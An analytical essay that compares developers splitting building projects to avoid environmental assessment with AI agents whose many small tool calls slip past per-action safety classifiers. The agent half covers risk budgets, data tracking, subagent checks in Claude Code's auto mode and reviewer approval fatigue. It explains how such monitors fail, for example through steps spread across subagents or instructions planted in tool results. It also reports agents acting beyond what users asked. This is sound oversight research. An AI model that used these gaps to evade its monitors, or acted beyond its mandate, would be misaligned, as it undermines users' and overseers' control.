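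A later survey of 121 practitioners was less encouraging. It found that people commonly discuss and adjust projects informally to avoid an assessment, and the researcher concluded that this can weaken the system if the aim is only to save money. The change probably matters more than the motive, because a smaller herd produces less manure whatever the farmer's reasons. But nobody then assesses the revised project, even though 499 homes on a wetland may do nearly as much damage as 600.

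The clearest evidence of shrinking comes from American pig farms. Farms with more than 2,500 pigs face stricter federal rules on manure, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened in 2003. In *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, Sneeringer and Key (2011) tested whether farms adjusted their size to avoid such rules. In the 2002 farm census, the number of farms varied smoothly with size across the 2,500 mark, but by 2007 there was a sharp break, with unexpectedly many farms just below it. According to the economists' summary, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (2012), about 8% of the farms near the limit that the rules might have covered had stayed under it, and up to 23% in some states.

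New farms accounted for most of the avoidance. Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012) puts the avoidance rate at 10.5% for new farms and 7.7% for all farms. A likely reason is that new farmers can still choose the size of their barns, while established farmers have already paid for theirs. The study can't attribute the avoidance to any one regulation, because states apply the federal rules differently.

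A farm that keeps 2,499 pigs instead of 3,000 produces about 700 fewer gallons of manure a day, at 1.4 gallons per pig. But if demand for pork stays the same, another farm may raise the other 501 pigs. If that farm is also below the limit, the total amount of manure is unchanged and all of it now falls under the looser rules. These rules govern how a farm operates, not whether it needs an impact assessment, so they are only indirect evidence about planning applications.

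Factories respond to limits in a similar way. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) found that many of the 46,348 US facilities they examined clustered just below the limits at which the Clean Air Act imposes stricter requirements. The usual limit is 100 tons a year, and their model suggests that some plants that would otherwise exceed it by up to about 24 tons shrink to stay under it. The limit applies to a plant's "potential to emit", an engineering estimate that a company can reduce by accepting a cap on operating hours. If the plant already operated within the cap, accepting it doesn't reduce actual emissions.

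A size limit can allow pollution to rise. An EPA rule that took effect in January 2026 again lets large emitters of hazardous air pollutants move to a tier with lighter requirements, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026). Suppose the limit is 10 tons and strict controls have cut a plant's emissions to 3. Once in the lighter tier, the plant could run its controls less and let emissions climb back towards 10 tons. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* describes this risk.

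### Testing for a crowd below the limit

Economists call a cluster of cases just below a limit "bunching". They test for it by assuming that, without an incentive to stay below the limit, the number of cases would change smoothly with size. Small housing schemes may be more common than large ones, but there is no natural reason for schemes of 499 homes to be far more common than schemes of 501.

Suppose 80 schemes fall within 20 homes of the limit, with 60 below it and 20 above. If developers ignored the limit, we would expect about 40 on each side, and the chance of an imbalance this large would be less than one in 50,000. The range has to be narrow because smaller schemes would outnumber larger ones over a wide range even if developers ignored the limit.

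The more formal version fits one curve to the cases below the limit and another to those above, then compares their heights where they meet the limit:

test statistic = (height just above − height just below) / standard error of the difference.

A large negative value means an unexpected excess below the limit. The result is more convincing if the excess appears only after the limit takes effect, as it did with the pig farms. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found the same pattern in public procurement. After a reform let public bodies preselect contractors for projects below new limits, contracts bunched under those limits, and the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners.

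The test also works at a much larger scale. One analysis covered more than two million public contracts in the EU, where contracts above a certain estimated value must follow stricter rules on competition. The buying authority makes this estimate itself, so it can keep the figure low. The analysis found that 10–13% of the authorities examined had a high probability of bunching. These authorities were also less likely to hold competitive tenders and more likely to award contracts to local firms.

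Some of those authorities were probably innocent. Only about 2,000 authorities had more than 20 contracts close enough to a limit to be tested. A rate of 10–13% implies that 200 to 260 of them looked suspicious, but at the usual 5% significance level, up to about 100 would look suspicious by chance even if all 2,000 were honest.

The missing data could matter more. In *Further thoughts on data and policy indicators a-propos two recent papers*, a comment on an earlier version of the analysis, Sanchez-Graells pointed out that authorities need not advertise contracts below the limits in the EU's database. Most authorities that keep contracts small to avoid the rules would therefore be missing from it. Sanchez-Graells was sure that bunching happens but doubted that this database could measure it.

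Bunching tests also miss most splitting. If the developer files the 600-home scheme as three applications for 200 homes each, none is near the 500-home threshold. To find the split, someone would have to search for neighbouring applications with related owners or shared roads.

### How European law decides what counts as one project

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that developers can't defeat the purpose of the assessment directive by splitting a project. The European Commission's *Commission Notice regarding application of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive* (2021) explains that if several projects are likely to have significant effects together, they must not all escape assessment.

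The Court has applied this rule to projects divided in several ways. Spain could not avoid assessing a long railway by dividing it into short sections. Madrid could not avoid an assessment by splitting work on its ring road into 15 sub-projects. Austria could not exempt a power line with 41 kilometres in Italy on the grounds that the 7.4 kilometres in Austria fell below its 15-kilometre limit.

The directive also covers projects built in stages. Since 1997 it has required countries to consider changes and extensions that may harm the environment. Since 2003, an extension to a project on the list for mandatory assessment has needed a full assessment if the extension alone exceeds the limit. For smaller extensions, officials have to judge whether the combined effects are significant.

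Some countries have added more specific rules. According to Ghirxi, Germany considers projects together if they share a site or facilities, Austria counts changes approved in the previous five years, and Sweden treats different developers as one. Such rules are easier to apply than a test of motive, but a developer might still avoid them, for example by waiting six years between changes or by building a second access road so that two projects don't share one.

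English courts ask whether a proposal is really an integral part of a larger development. In the 2013 Burridge case, a company wanted to build a renewable energy plant that would supply gas through an underground pipe to a heat and power plant about a kilometre away. The Court of Appeal held that the two plants were a single project, according to Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting*.

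In the Wingfield case of 2019, the High Court considered a scheme of up to 370 homes in Canterbury, next to a site that already had outline permission. The barrister Oliver Lawrence, in *When two become one*, sets out the four factors the judge used:

- whether the same person owns or promotes both sites
- whether the council decides both applications at the same time
- whether one part can function without the other
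- whether each part is justified on its own merits

The judge found that the two Canterbury sites were separate projects. The council decides whether sites form one project or several, and a court will overturn its decision only if it is irrational or breaks another rule of public law, so either answer is hard to challenge.

But councils don't always win. One council approved a bridge over a railway to open up land for housing, though the bridge had no road at either end. The council and the High Court treated the bridge as a separate project, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The law firm Brodies calls this a rare example of a court finding improper splitting. In another case, judges accepted that a pumping station was separate from a large housing development because it would serve other developments too.

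### What remains of the American tests

In the United States, a company might split a project that needs a full impact statement into several parts that each qualify for an exclusion or a short assessment. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations addressed this by telling agencies to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another that might need an impact statement, if one could not proceed without the other, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that they depended on for their justification.

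Courts often asked whether each part had "independent utility", meaning it would be worth building even if the others never went ahead. A bypass between two existing roads usually has independent utility, but a road built only to reach timber the government plans to sell does not. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court required the Forest Service to study such a road and the timber sales together.

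The Council has withdrawn those regulations, so no common regulation requires the connected-actions test, though agencies can keep it in their own procedures. The Department of the Interior (2026) issued its own handbook in February. In a comment letter, the environmental law group Earthjustice called the department's approach to segmentation and connected actions inappropriate.

The Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court ruled that the board should have studied the effects of more oil drilling at one end of the journey and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency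 need not analyse projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving, or outside its control. Courts must also defer substantially to the agency's environmental review.

The ruling concerned the effects of other projects. It did not authorise agencies to divide a single project, and it did not overturn *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), in which the Court said that agencies must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have combined effects on a region. Courts can therefore still sensibly ask whether each part of a project has independent utility. But an agency that calls two parts separate is now more likely to win, and a developer can avoid having proposals pending together by filing them one after another.

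Appeals courts have extended this deference to the shorter assessments that splitting a project is likely to produce. According to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026), one court found the ruling "fully applicable" to these assessments, and another said deference has "even greater force" for them. Agencies won about 92% of the first 13 cases counted by NAEP, the professional association for environmental specialists. Thirteen cases are too few to measure the ruling's effect, especially since agencies usually won such lawsuits before the ruling.

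### Three applications for one farm

Suppose the developer of the 600 homes uses three companies from the same corporate group. They apply several months apart, each for 200 homes on a different field. The first application includes the only access road and a pumping station large enough for all three fields.

| Wingfield factor | The farm | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | One group controls all three companies | One project |
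| Simultaneous decisions | The council decides the applications months apart | Several projects |
| Functional interdependence | The second and third fields need the first field's road | One project |
| Justified alone | The first 200 homes might be, but the others need the road | Mixed |

The separate dates deserve little weight, because the developer chose them. The pumping station, the road and the common ownership together make a strong case for treating the farm as one project, though the station alone wouldn't be decisive, since one station can serve several separate developments. The council should then count 600 homes and require a full assessment. If it decided otherwise, opponents would have to persuade a judge that the decision was irrational or unlawful.

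In the United States, the case would arise only if a federal agency had a decision to make, such as whether to permit filling wetlands on each field. The second and third fields would fail the test of independent utility because nobody could reach the homes there without the first field's road. Under the old regulations, they would also have been connected actions. An agency might now argue that the later fields are separate in time, but that would be hard to defend when the first field's pumping station is sized for 600 homes.

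If three unrelated builders owned the fields and each built its own road and drains, there would probably be three projects rather than one, even though the same 600 families would use the same local roads.

### Why counting cumulative effects is weaker

When officials treat projects as separate, they can still consider their cumulative effects, meaning the combined effects of a project and its neighbours. But as Lawrence explains, this is generally narrower than assessing the projects as one, and it may not trigger a full assessment. The three fields, for example, have 600 homes between them, but no single project exceeds the limit of 500.

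The order of the applications also matters. In English screening, officials count existing and approved developments. Suppose the nearest junction can handle traffic from 450 new homes. The first field adds 200 homes and the second brings the total to 400, so officials see no problem with either. The third takes the total to 600, which would overload the junction. By then, 400 homes have permission and the route of the access road is settled. A system that checks an agent's commands one at a time can go wrong in the same way.

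If officials had assessed the whole farm at the start, they could have asked for a different layout, a larger junction or fewer homes on every field. By the third application, they can change only the last 200 homes. The developer can also argue that most of the traffic comes from homes the council has already approved.

Officials may also leave a future project out of the calculation because they know too little about it. Brodies describes a case in which the government approved two offshore wind farms without assessing the cumulative effects of a planned substation extension. The court accepted that the plans for the extension were too preliminary to assess reliably. Leaving a project out is reasonable when the plans really are uncertain, but it gives developers a reason to keep later phases vague.

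Treating all nearby projects as one would be excessive. A Spanish court warned that combining every wind farm in a province would be "disproportionate". But small, unrelated projects can together cause serious harm, as screened-out projects did through land loss in Trentino, and no test for a single project would catch that. Enríquez de Salamanca recommends strengthening strategic environmental assessment, in which officials study a whole plan or programme before individual projects come forward.

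Developers who have honest reasons to build in phases can, under English practice, have the whole project assessed before they settle every detail. The developer describes the largest and smallest versions that might go ahead, and the assessment covers that range. A developer unsure about building the last 150 homes could therefore have all 600 assessed at the start. Critics quoted by Ghirxi warn that the range can be too broad for the assessment to show much about the real effects, especially in combination with other projects.

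## How can many small agent actions be judged as one?

An agent splits every task because it acts through one tool call at a time, whereas a developer has to choose to split a project. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, yet together they expose a confidential document. Repeating one harmless step can also do damage. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *RATION* that an agent with permission to restart a service could restart it so often that nobody can use it.

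Somebody could also split a harmful task on purpose, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) warns. Most of the problem needs no such intent, though.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, each with a 2% chance of doing harm, and the screen holds up any step with a risk above 5%. Every step passes. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

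With a risk budget, the harness instead adds up the estimated risk of each step it allows and triggers a review when the sum reaches a limit. In this example, a 20% limit triggers a review after ten steps.

Real actions are probably much safer than this, but some sessions are much longer. The median session that Zhu and colleagues logged had 25 tool calls. If one action in 1,000 does harm, a session of that length would have about a 2.5% chance of harm, and a session of 1,438 calls would have a 76% chance. At that rate of harm, the same budget would require a review every 200 actions.

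Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harm can't be greater than the sum of each step's chance of harm, though it can be far smaller.

| How the harms are related | Chance of harm after 10 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All the steps do harm or none does | 2% | 2% |
| Independent | 18% | 55% |
| No two steps can both do harm | 20% | 80% |

The first row could describe an agent that guesses which server is the test server and then runs 40 commands on it. All 40 are harmless if the guess is right and harmful if it is wrong. A budget triggers a review after ten steps here too, which seems too early if we care only whether any harm occurs. The early review makes more sense if each harmful step adds to the damage, because the expected number of harmful steps is 0.8 in all three rows.

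The sum assumes that each 2% is right for that step at that point in the session. An email may carry almost no risk in general, but it is certain to leak a secret if the agent has just pasted one into it. If the harness estimates each step's risk without accounting for earlier steps, the total stays low even though the email leaks the secret. A simple sum also treats all harms as equal, so a 2% chance of losing a draft uses up as much of the budget as a 2% chance of losing a production database.

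In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the risk of harm in a single step and in a whole session. They replayed 984 recorded runs by each of two small AI models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which web pages and other tool results may contain planted instructions. For one model, a gate designed to limit the rate of harmful steps kept that rate at 2.7%, but 13.3% of the runs included harm. For the other, the figures were 4.4% and 22.5%. Without the gate, the same proportions of runs included harm. The researchers counted only the first harm in each run and divided it by the number of steps, so a long run that did harm still had a low rate.

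### From one command to a whole session

Claude Code's auto mode already judges a script, or several commands joined on one line, as a whole. Some of Anthropic's newer rules connect commands that are further apart. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, the classifier blocks the deletion unless it can find where the agent set that variable. The agent can try again with the exact path. The agent may also delete jobs that it created earlier in the same session, which the classifier can check only by looking back at earlier actions.

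In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the agent writes a program that calls several tools, and the classifier reviews the program once instead of reviewing each call. This saves time, but the classifier may have to approve calls that depend on data the program hasn't fetched yet.

A plan is an even larger unit. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes, but it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan first, then choose whether to review each edit or leave the rest to auto mode. Users reject plans far more often than single commands. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a model that reviews plans and suggests how to make them safer, though each check adds a delay.

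A plan shows how the steps fit together before any of them can do damage, but it may not show why the user wants them. *NEXUS* (2026) reports a test of a plan checker on 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones, which often used the same tools. The checker received the planned tools but not the user's request. The published rates imply that it flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and 120 of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A plan also can't include what the agent will read along the way, such as a web page that may change the agent's course after the user has approved the plan.

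Reviewing at the session level, as auto mode's classifier does, fills some of these gaps. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a similar check for groups of agents. The check can stop a message containing protected data even if one agent read the data and another is about to send it.

Anthropic does not describe a running total of risk in auto mode. It describes counts of blocked actions, which would stay at zero if an agent took 40 slightly risky actions and all of them were allowed.

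Even a session can be too small a unit to judge if the agent remembers things between sessions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that an agent might store a password during one task and use it in another, even though each session complies with its own policy. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested eight memory designs and found that violations became more likely as memories built up over many ordinary tasks. A check on what the agent retrieved from memory caught at least 97% of the test cases that triggered violations.

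### When one agent delegates to another

An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own session. The first agent's instructions appear in that session where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier given only the subagent's session will treat those instructions as the user's.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up some test data, and the agent tells a subagent to delete a storage folder called *results-old*, which the user never mentioned. Auto mode allows a dangerous action only if someone has named both the action and its exact target. Judged from the subagent's session alone, the agent's instruction meets that requirement.

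Anthropic therefore has the classifier review delegated work at three points:

- Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads the task description and can refuse it. At this point it can still see that the agent, and not the user, chose the folder.
- While the subagent works, each action goes through the usual rules, even if the subagent's own settings ask for looser ones.
- When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, in case something it read has hijacked it.

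The last check can only attach a warning to the report. Any harmful action that passed the earlier checks has already happened, and discarding the report wouldn't undo it. The classifier also reviews messages that agents send each other during the work.

These checks don't add up the risk across subagents. Suppose the agent divides the 40 steps equally among five subagents. Each subagent's eight steps add up to 16% risk, which is under its own 20% budget, so none gets a review, but the whole task still has a 55% chance of harm. The 600-home farm example has the same problem. Only a budget shared by all the subagents would catch it.

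### Budgets in practice

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets one risk budget for a whole task. Before each step, the system generates several possible outcomes, scores their risk and gives the worst ones the most weight, so that a low average doesn't hide a rare disaster. If the weighted score fits within the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the system deducts the step's risk from the budget. Otherwise, the system rejects the step and asks the agent for another. If the retries also fail, it ends the task.

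This defence reduced the average success rate of one kind of attack across four models from 77% to 45%. Removing the budget weakened the defence more than removing any other part the researchers tested, and raised the success rate to 85.5%. That is higher than with no defence, so the comparison may exaggerate the budget's contribution. A system that still fails against 45% of these attacks needs other protection.

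Du and colleagues' system, RATION, uses simpler quantities. Some limits come from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails. Others come from past runs of similar tasks and cover the number of tool calls, the number of actions that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, RATION sets each of these limits at the 95th percentile of normal runs. If the agent exceeds a limit, RATION holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the limit by half.

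On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, 22.4% of attacks still succeeded with limits on single actions. Adding totals from the user's request reduced this to 9.1%, and a further control reduced it to 5.9%. Limits based on past runs then cut it to 1.4%, but the agent completed fewer tasks while under attack (57.3%, down from 63.6%). On a set of telecom tasks from another benchmark, the limits based on past runs did not change the attack success rate.

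Counting actions can miss a small number of actions with a large effect, since a single command can delete a database. Europe's size limits for building projects have the same weakness. If the limit is set at the 95th percentile, about one normal run in twenty will also exceed it.

Yu and colleagues avoid adding up step risks altogether. They replay recorded runs with the gate at different levels of strictness and count how many runs do harm before the gate stops them. They then choose the most permissive setting that satisfies

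(1 + number of harmful runs) / (number of runs + 1) ≤ budget.

With 492 runs and a budget of 5%, the chosen setting can allow at most 23 harmful runs. The researchers count whole runs, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. But the method assumes future runs will resemble the recorded ones, and it limits harm only on average. It also covers only the kinds of harm the researchers chose to record.

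### Following the data

Software can connect the steps of a leak by tracking where data goes. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses, label data by its origin and block it from reaching certain sensitive actions. If an agent copies a field from a private certificate into a note and emails the note, the label should follow the field so that the system can block the email. Unrelated emails can go out normally.

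Data is hard to track through an agent's actions because agents rewrite it. Conventional tracking follows exact values through a program, but an agent may summarise or translate a document, leaving no exact copy to follow. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tool that tries to reconstruct the connections between original and rewritten data, but only after the agent has finished. Yu and colleagues tested how much their own tracker depended on visible clues. In their constructed examples, it found every leak when it had either a record of the data's origin or the exact text, and none when it had neither.

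Strict tracking can also stop an agent from doing its job. In tests by Du and colleagues, CaMeL cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 62.5% to 0.2%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86% to 42.5%. On AgentDyn, it completed no ordinary tasks. Du and colleagues were promoting a rival design, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

### One task under the legal tests

The tests that courts use to decide what counts as a single building project also help decide which agent actions to judge as one. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a supplier the delivery schedule and to fix a spelling mistake on the company's website. The schedule is in a spreadsheet that also contains customers' addresses.

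| Step | Purpose | Connection with other steps | Worth doing alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the spreadsheet to a new folder | Send the schedule | The link will point to this folder | Hardly |
| Make the folder public | Send the schedule | The supplier can't open the link without it | No |
| Email the link | Send the schedule | Needs both earlier steps | No |
| Correct the spelling | Fix the website | None | Yes |

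The first three steps belong together on all three tests, and the correction is separate. The best time to review the group is just before the agent makes the folder public, since that is the first step that exposes anything. A reviewer who sees the steps together can ask why a supplier needs a public folder full of addresses and suggest sending only the schedule.

Common purpose is the weakest test for agents, because a broad request such as "get the release ready" gives hundreds of unrelated steps the same purpose. Dependence is more useful, and software can often find it in the session's record. But the grouping has to change as the agent works, because the agent may decide to make the folder public only after it fails to attach the spreadsheet. A developer, by contrast, can draw the whole farm before applying for permission.

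### The price of a larger unit

Waiting to see more of an agent's steps before judging them means intervening later. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes when it finished at 5 a.m. Proposed changes can wait until morning because nobody has used them yet, but a review of the whole session would come too late to stop a deletion at midnight.

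Software can try to predict trouble from an agent's steps so far. The guard built by Lin and colleagues keeps a compact summary of the session and estimates both an action's immediate danger and the danger building up. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. Whether an early warning counts as a success is debatable. *StepShield* (2026) proposes counting the steps between an agent's first bad step and the alarm. It treats an alarm before that first bad step as premature, because the detector has reacted to harmless behaviour.

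Larger units also take more reading. A screen that rereads the full history before every action must read 5,050 entries over a 100-step session, and more than a million over 1,438 steps. A model that judges whole sequences well also may not judge single actions well. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that one specialised guard model did better than the general model it came from on whole sequences but worse on single actions.

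Finally, checking a longer history can make the screen stop more harmless work. Yu and colleagues built 2,000 artificial runs that mixed private and public tasks. About 39% of the runs contained a leak. A gate that checked the full history stopped every run, while one that checked only the records connected to the proposed action stopped all the runs with leaks and no others.

The advantage was less clear on AgentDojo, where randomly selected records worked about as well as the connected ones. With a budget of 5%, both kinds of gate reduced the share of harmful runs from 13.3% to 3.5% for one model, but the share of tasks it finished without being stopped fell from 43.6% to about 17%. For the other model, the gates stopped almost every run.

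## What does review cost, and what does overload do to reviewers?

Checking a longer stretch of an agent's work takes more computing, and asking a person about it takes up that person's attention. Environmental agencies face the same problem, but their deeper reviews take months or years, and they may have few officials to carry them out.

### Time and money

The table gives typical figures for each tier. The time for a US environmental assessment is Zapatka and Landau's median for clean-energy projects, and the time for an impact statement is the 2024 median from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The US costs are a 2003 task force's estimates, which the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats reported. The European figures are national authorities' estimates from the European Commission's *Collection of information and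 data* (2024), and the costs are what developers pay.

| Review | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| US categorical exclusion | Days or weeks | No general figure |
| US environmental assessment | 10 months | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| US impact statement | 2.2 years | $250,000 to $2 million |
| EU screening | 3.7 months | €4,000 to €7,000 |
| EU full assessment, including screening | 20.6 months | €10,000 to €92,000, but up to €400,000 in Denmark |

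US agencies now complete impact statements faster. The 2020 study, whose data are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Timelines*, covered 1,276 statements from 2010 to 2018 and found a median of 3.5 years. It measured time to the agency's final decision, while the newer study measures time to the final statement, which usually comes about three months earlier. But even on the old measure, the median fell to 2.5 years for 2021 to 2024. Of the 1,903 statements in the newer study, 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

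Since 2023, agencies have had one year by law to finish an assessment and two years to finish an impact statement, though they can extend both limits. In a letter to Congress, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) counted 153 late assessments but only two late statements in the first two years. The low count of late statements is weak evidence that agencies can meet the two-year limit, because even a statement begun on the day the law took effect would only just have come due.

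GAO found in 2014 that agencies did not routinely track costs. The Department of Energy did track its payments to contractors, which ranged from $60,000 to $85 million per statement. A few very large payments raised the average to $6.6 million, compared with the $1.4 million median mentioned earlier.

European law normally gives officials 90 days to screen a project. National averages ranged from one month to 11, with Italy the slowest, and seven countries averaged more than three months. The 20.6 months for a full assessment is nearly twice the 11.3 months in a 2010 study. But the two studies' questions differed, and the newer total adds up averages for each step, which come from different sets of countries.

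Officials work on a project for only a small part of that time. For a fuel depot in Luxembourg, they spent 16 hours on screening and 166 hours, or about four working weeks, on the whole procedure. A power line in Finland took them 1,872 hours. Developers usually spend more than the authorities do, because they pay for the studies. But seven developers in the European Commission's case studies could compare the cost of the assessment with the cost of the project, and for each of them it was at most 0.5%.

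### Short-staffed offices

Ten EU countries blamed delays on a lack of staff, expertise or other resources, which made it the most common explanation. The data can't confirm it, because too few countries reported staff numbers in both 2010 and 2023 to compare them, and procedures became longer even though many countries were assessing fewer projects.

American agencies also had to explain their missed deadlines. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, accounted for 85 of the 153 late assessments. It explained many of them with the same sentence, that internal delay "potentially included such factors as large workload", which is too vague to be strong evidence of overload. One California air base gave more specific reasons. It had lost half its natural resources staff and a hiring freeze was hampering efforts to replace them, according to the list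 compiled by the Council on Environmental Quality. In many other cases, agencies blamed applicants for slow replies or changed plans.

There is very little evidence on whether overload changes which tier officials choose. The records show late decisions, but not whether tired officials read files less carefully. Overload could push decisions either way. An overloaded official might clear a doubtful project, since a full assessment like the one in Luxembourg takes ten times as many hours as screening. Or the official might order an assessment to be safe and leave the developer to pay for the studies. Kilroy wants Irish councils to set up specialist vetting desks, but the case for them is based on delays, not wrong decisions. Comparing the same office's decisions in busy and quiet months would be a better test.

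A planning office that falls behind can let applications queue. But someone answering an agent's permission prompts holds up their own work until they respond, so they have a reason to answer faster.

### One dangerous prompt among many

The best measurement of what happens then comes from a 2026 experiment by Anthropic. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

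Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Combining the two would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

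Testers also got worse as they went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may come from a change in who was being tested, because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved five out of six dangerous commands.

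The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working with their own code or data, and an engineer might read more carefully when a command could wipe their own company's database. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless prompts that the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. That matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. The classifier has missed between 5.7% and 81% of the dangerous actions in other sets, as described earlier.

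People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions.

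The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but some differences probably matter. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were improper, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The prompts described each action in plain language, and nobody saw more than 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue.

Yan's results also suggest that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. A second group saw only ten actions, chosen by a model, which included all seven improper ones. They blocked 53.9% of the improper actions. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Most chose to be asked each time, and they then approved 66.8% of the improper actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for the group that saw every action.

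### What users do in real sessions

Users of Claude Code now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast supports Anthropic's suspicion that many approvals are reflexive, since the same people are evidently willing to reject things. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and they have fewer reasons to refuse a harmless command. Plans also give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts them among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve.

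In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 36% for giving the agent access to the internet or other outside services, and 21% for letting it read passwords and other sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved some actions without close review.

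Developers who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues found that heavier use of agents didn't fully explain this gap. The data are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit carelessness.

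### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

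These users chose their own modes, so the gap may reflect how they chose. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. If many engineers do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can cause serious harm, and they could show more of that harm even if manual review prevents some of it.

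The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and Anthropic's systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then do slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic hasn't published the true flagging rates, which could favour either mode. The comparison fits the experiment with paid testers, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

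### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue has several causes that reinforce each other. Harmful actions are rare, so approving without reading rarely leads to a bad result. After a few hundred approvals without one, clicking "yes" is a habit.

Reading an action carefully also very rarely prevents harm. Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that pace, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer reads for a little over two hours per harmful action. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they read for about 16 hours for each harm they prevent. The classifier uses a little extra computing per action, and Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for that computing.

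Prompts also arrive while people are busy with something else. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automated systems less closely when they have other tasks, and that they pay less attention to a warning each time it returns. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions in parallel. If every action triggered a prompt, each session would interrupt his work on the others, and he would have to remember what each agent was doing before he could judge its next command.

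Even an attentive person may not know what a command does. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 incident reports. Their example is *python3 setup.py*, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the script. This may help explain why Anthropic's fresh testers did so badly, though the company describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous.

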